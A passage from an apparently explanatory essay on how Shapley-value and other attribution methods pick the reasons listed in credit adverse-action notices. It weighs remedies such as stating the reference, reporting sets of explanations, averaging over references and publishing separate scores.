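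The treatment of interactions is harder to justify. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high utilization, which together raise the log-odds by 4 but have no effect separately. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, and their Shapley values are the same. History and utilization get Shapley values of 2 each, so a notice giving the top two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the utilization figure was an error, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

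Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing. Neither factor would then count as a reason. Shapley values divide the penalty between them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason against the Shapley ranking in some cases, but does not determine what should replace it. In their example, the limit of two reasons causes part of the difficulty, because a notice with four would include every factor. They leave for later work what counts in a notice's favor and how to combine the comparisons.

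*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the reference. When contributions add up exactly, they account for the chosen comparison but do not show that it was the right one. Grouping also hides detail. If the leading group is revolving credit, a reader cannot tell from the values whether the applicant's balance was too high, the limit too low, or the utilization too high.

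### The cost of each remedy

The easiest remedy is to state what the explanation claims. A lender could write that it compared the applicant with people who just qualified, and that the listed factors account for most of the difference. For researchers, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting an attribution's assumptions, such as the reference and the meaning of an absent feature. Someone must still justify the choice of claim, since a company can openly state whichever one suits its product. A technical statement is also little use to most applicants.

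Reporting a set of explanations reveals redundant evidence, such as the tennis player's shorts that were enough for the label "racket". However, it takes more computation, and no tool is guaranteed to find every explanation. Readers also have limited attention, so a useful set may have to be short, in line with the advice against giving more than four reasons. The report must still state whether each region is enough for the answer or whether the answer depends on it, because these two claims pick out different sets of regions.

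Using several references makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* takes a weighted average of the contributions over many references. Five groups of factors require a manageable 32 model runs per reference, but ten separate factors require 1,024. A bigger problem is that an average can hide a reversal in the factors' ranking. In the example with credit history and inquiries, averaging the excellent and barely approved references gives 1.1 for history and 0.85 for inquiries. This ranks history first, although the comparison closest to the lender's decision ranks inquiries first. Reporting the range across references would reveal the conflict but make the explanation longer.

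Publishing several scores separately preserves differences that are lost in an average. If sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both rescaled so that 1 is best, an explanation that scores 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average as one that scores 0.5 on both. But the first explanation identifies evidence that is nearly enough to produce the answer by itself, even though the model can nearly do without it. With separate scores, however, there is often no overall winner, and a company can advertise whichever score is most favorable. Naming the relevant score before seeing the results would limit this, but that requires first deciding what the explanation is supposed to claim. A lender has to make this decision however many scores it publishes, because it still has to choose which reasons to put in the notice.
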